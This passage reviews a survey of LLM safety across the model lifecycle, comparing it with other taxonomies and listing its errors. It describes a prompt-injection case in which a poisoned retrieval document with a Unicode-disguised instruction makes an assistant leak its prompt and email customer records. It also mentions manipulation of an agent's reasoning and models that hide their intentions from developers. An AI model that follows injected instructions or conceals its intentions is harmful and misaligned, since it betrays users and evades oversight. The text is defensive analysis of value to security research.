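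Attack success also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

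Human attackers also succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models in a Gray Swan competition described by Dziemian (2026), in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 indirect prompt injections.

### How the survey's forecasts have held up

Wang and colleagues predicted that automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks to find a model's weaknesses, would form a loop with defense, with each new attack leading to a better defense and tests changing as attacks did. They also expected defenses to adapt to the context of each request and perhaps update themselves while in use.

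The forecast about automated red teaming looks accurate so far. OpenAI now has a model, GPT-Red, that generates attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, so attacks through outside content remained harder to defend against.

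Less evidence supports defenses that adapt during use. The falling rates come from comparing one model with its successor, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLM security, attributes the drop to developers training models to resist injection. That training changes the parameters before release, whereas the survey's deployment chapter is mostly about protecting a model whose parameters are fixed. Willison still advises against using these models where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a cleverer attack could succeed even after 6,000 have failed.

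The forecast that tests would become richer has only partly come true. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for four settings and for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported one score for one setting, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

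## How does it compare with other surveys, and how reliable is it?

Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first safety survey to cover the whole lifecycle of LLMs. They support this with a table in the introduction that compares their survey with 25 earlier ones. Only theirs has a tick in all six columns: data, pre-training, model editing, fine-tuning, deployment and evaluation.

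A second table, in the post-training chapter, weakens the claim. It covers six earlier surveys, and one of them, *Large Language Model Safety: A Holistic Survey*, has a tick for every stage except "post-process". Shi and colleagues posted it in December 2024, four months before Wang and colleagues posted theirs, but it isn't in the introduction's table.

The survey doesn't define "post-process". The term probably means safety recovery, because the only earlier survey with a tick in that column is about harmful fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues took their division into alignment, fine-tuning and recovery from that survey. So by their own account, another group had already covered nearly the whole lifecycle. They may still have a much smaller claim to novelty, as the first to cover safety recovery, model editing and multi-agent systems along with everything else.

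Some of the marks also look wrong. *Safety at Scale*, a survey that Ma and colleagues posted in February 2025, gets crosses for data and pre-training even though it reviews data poisoning and backdoors. Its lead author, Xingjun Ma, also co-wrote the full-stack survey, so Wang and colleagues probably knew what *Safety at Scale* covered. They may have given a tick only when a survey had a separate chapter on a stage, but they don't state their rule, and that rule would penalize surveys that organize their material differently.

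### One attack under several schemes

The most similar later work is *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026), which uses eight stages: data collection, pre-training, alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and maintenance.

The supply chain stage fills a gap, because Wang and colleagues mention the supply chain only in passing, with one tool for finding poisoned models. People who download an open model also download adapters, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and often code that runs when the model loads. An attacker could tamper with any of these.

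Natanzi and Tang also give an example of an attack that crosses several stages. A company's assistant searches a store of documents before it answers. An attacker adds a document containing an instruction disguised with unusual Unicode characters so that filters miss it. The assistant retrieves the document, follows the instruction and reveals its hidden prompt. It then calls a tool that has more permissions than the task needs, perhaps one that can email customer records to anyone.

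In the full-stack survey, this attack would go under indirect prompt injection, with related material in the sections on memory and tools. Natanzi and Tang would record all the stages it passes through, and two further things:

- **What the attacker can do.** Here, the attacker can add documents to the store. Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker, from someone who can only type prompts to an insider with access to logs and settings. Wang and colleagues mostly use labels such as "black-box", which describe access to the model but not to the documents around it.
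- **What the attack damages.** Here it damages confidentiality, because the assistant reveals its prompt and the customer records. It also damages what Natanzi and Tang call agency control, which means keeping a system from doing more than its user authorized.

These details help a defender see several places to stop the attack. The company could restrict who adds documents, mark retrieved text as untrusted, or remove the tool's extra permissions. Natanzi and Tang prefer limits like the last one wherever possible.

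They also rank deployments by risk, which the full-stack survey doesn't do. A public chatbot without tools gets medium priority, while an agent that handles email or browses the web gets high priority, even if both use the same model. They write the risk as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where the letters stand for exposure, feasibility for the attacker, impact, maturity of the defenses, and observability (whether the company could reconstruct what happened). But they never define f or say how to measure its inputs, so the formula is in effect a checklist.

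Their survey has much less detail on individual methods. It cites about 60 works and covers fine-tuning attacks and defenses in a few paragraphs. A researcher looking for ways to protect a model during fine-tuning would find far more in the full-stack survey.

Other surveys would classify the poisoned document differently. *Safety at Scale* is organized by type of model and covers vision models, language models, models that combine the two, image generators and agents separately. This suits a reader who works with one type, but techniques such as poisoning recur under each one.

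*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) sorts vulnerabilities by the part of an agent where they arise. Its four layers are perception (taking in text and other input), brain (reasoning and planning), action (using tools and running code) and interaction (exchanging information with other agents and with memory).

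The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025 (AI 100-2e2025). It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, methods, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. For generative models, the attacker's goals are to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information, or make the model do something its developers forbid. The taxonomy is less useful for harms that don't involve an attacker, such as hallucination.

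OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. Its 2025 edition starts with prompt injection and also includes supply chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power than it needs. In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents.

| Basis for sorting | Example | Question it answers best | Where the poisoned document would go |
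| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifecycle stage | Wang and colleagues | What can go wrong at the step I'm working on? | Deployment, under indirect prompt injection |
| Stage, attacker's access and damage | Natanzi and Tang | How does an attack move through my system, and where could I stop it? | Retrieval, prompting and tool use together |
| Model type | *Safety at Scale* | What threatens the kind of model I use? | Agents |
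| Agent component | Hossain and colleagues | Which part of my agent needs protection? | Perception, with effects on action |
| Attacker's goal and method | NIST | Who might attack, what do they want, and what would they need? | Indirect prompt injection, to extract private information |
| Practitioners' risk list | OWASP | What should my team check first? | Several entries, including prompt injection and excessive agency |

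A company about to release an assistant would do better to start with OWASP's list than with the full-stack survey, which covers hundreds of attacks without ranking them by importance. The survey is more useful to someone who is new to research on a topic such as alignment data and wants to know what people have tried.

### Does it neglect agents?

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, call the full-stack survey comprehensive but say it treats agent behavior as a secondary concern. They accept that it discusses the risks of agents, but object that it doesn't organize those risks around planning, tools, memory or coordination between agents.

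The text doesn't seem to support the complaint for three of the four. The survey has separate sections on tools, memory and multi-agent systems, and another on how agents communicate. It also divides these topics further, for example by sorting attacks on tools into jailbreaks, injections, backdoors and manipulation of what a tool returns.

The complaint about planning is fair. The survey's roadmap lists four areas of research on agent safety: tools, memory, communication and the agent's "brain", or how it makes decisions. The first three have their own sections, but the brain doesn't. The closest material is a paragraph on reasoning in the section about an agent's environment, which describes four systems: one each for checking the safety of industrial robots, programming factory controllers, protecting medical data and detecting anomalies in organizations. None of the descriptions involves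 an attacker changing an agent's plan.

Such an attack can be hard to notice. Suppose an agent is comparing suppliers for a company, and an attacker feeds it several slightly misleading facts. Each fact is plausible and every tool call is normal, but together the facts lead the agent to recommend the attacker's firm. Hossain and colleagues call this manipulation of reasoning and distinguish it from goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the agent's objective. They found that 35 of the 85 papers they reviewed reported weaknesses in the brain layer, though some of those papers appeared after the latest version of the full-stack survey.

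The full-stack survey has some relevant material in other parts. The section on tools describes a backdoor that changes an agent's intermediate steps. The post-training chapter discusses models that learn to hide their intentions when developers penalize them for revealing bad ones in their written reasoning. Lazer and colleagues count evading oversight among the main risks of agents, but someone who read only the agent sections of the full-stack survey would miss the post-training discussion.

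Lazer and colleagues also want a survey to follow agents through whole tasks, such as detecting, investigating and responding to an intrusion. This criticism holds too, because the full-stack survey mostly examines an agent's parts one at a time. But the criticism partly reflects their own subject, cybersecurity, and they make a similar objection to several surveys that are entirely about agents.

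### How the authors chose their papers

Wang and colleagues describe their work as a systematic literature review. Such reviews usually include the search terms and the rules for including papers, so that others can repeat the search, but this survey gives neither. It also doesn't name the databases searched or say whether anyone checked that two readers would classify a paper the same way. Readers can't tell whether Wang and colleagues rejected a missing paper or never found it.

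Hossain and colleagues give much more detail. They followed PRISMA 2020, guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, and searched six databases using queries that combined agent and security terms. They screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025.

One reviewer classified most of the papers, and a second independently classified 15 of them. They agreed on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time and on the type of paper (such as attack or defense) 98% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa:

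κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The results of 0.88 and 0.93 are high, but 15 papers is a small sample.

Hossain and colleagues reviewed a defined set of papers, so they could count what researchers had studied. They found 47 papers mainly about attacks and 12 mainly about defenses, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. They report that 66% of the papers dealt with the perception layer and only 4.7% with the action layer, where an agent can do the most damage. They suggest this is partly because some attacks are easier to test. A researcher can test a prompt injection through an ordinary model API, but needs a working agent to test an attack on code execution. Wang and colleagues also say that defenses for agents' tools have received less study than attacks, but they can't say by how much.

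The counts are less reliable than they look. Later in the same review, Hossain and colleagues count 17 defense papers because they add five that limit the damage from attacks without detecting them, which would lower the ratio to about 2.8 to 1. The 4.7% figure represents four papers, but the review's table of vulnerabilities cites nine different papers on the action layer. The table also lists 15 types of vulnerability, while the abstract gives the number as 13.

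A published method makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't guarantee accurate results. The broad conclusion that attacks get more attention than defenses holds with either ratio. The claim about the action layer is weaker, because nine papers would be about 11% of the total.

The full-stack survey covers roughly ten times as many papers, and that breadth is useful. A search limited to agents would miss most work on harmful fine-tuning, even though an agent built on a damaged model inherits the damage. The survey also introduces readers to topics they might not have thought to look for, such as unlearning, synthetic data and reward hacking.

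The survey covers more than 20 papers per page on average in about 35 pages of main text, so most papers get a sentence or less. Its largest table, on attacks against deployed models, gives the datasets, target models and metrics for dozens of methods, but no results. For example, it lists attack success rate as the metric for the jailbreak GCG but doesn't give the rate. This makes it hard to tell which attacks are serious threats and which barely work.

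### Errors in the survey

Some errors would mislead a reader who didn't check the original papers. The worst may be the description of DEPN ("detecting and editing privacy neurons"). DEPN finds the neurons associated with private information and sets their activations to zero, so that the model is less likely to reveal that information. Wang and colleagues say that it edits these neurons to make the model output private information, and their table on model editing marks it as an attack, not a defense. A few paragraphs later, in the section on unlearning, they cite the same paper among methods for counteracting unwanted knowledge.

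The "Full Stack Safety" survey also reverses the rule behind the membership test MIN-K% PROB, stating that passages with few improbable words were not in the training data. The paper that introduced the test says that unseen text tends to contain "a few" improbable words, so the mistake may have come from dropping the "a".

The table of attacks on deployed models also has errors. For GCG and a related method, AmpleGCG, it lists the target models as datasets and the dataset as a target model. It dates MIN-K%++ to 2022, a year before MIN-K% PROB, the method that MIN-K%++ improves on.

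Petals, Medusa and six similar systems for speeding up models also don't belong in the survey's list of security controls. Faster systems can help a service cope with heavy traffic, but the survey doesn't give this as a reason for including them.

The survey's chapter on commercial applications says the EU AI Act classifies LLMs as high-risk AI systems, but the Act mainly assigns that label according to what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, whether or not it uses an LLM, while an LLM that helps someone write emails usually isn't. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A company that relied on the survey could prepare for the wrong obligations.

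Other errors are cosmetic. Version 4 still contains a drafting note, beginning "wenjie:", in its list of jailbreak strategies. Question marks replace the citation for a benchmark called Agent Security Bench in a table and in the text. The paragraph on protocol defenses runs pieces of different sentences together, and a diagram of defenses is captioned as an overview of attacks.

None of these slips changes a conclusion, but a careful reading of the whole text would have caught them. They are still in the fourth version, so it is more likely that other errors like the one about DEPN are too.
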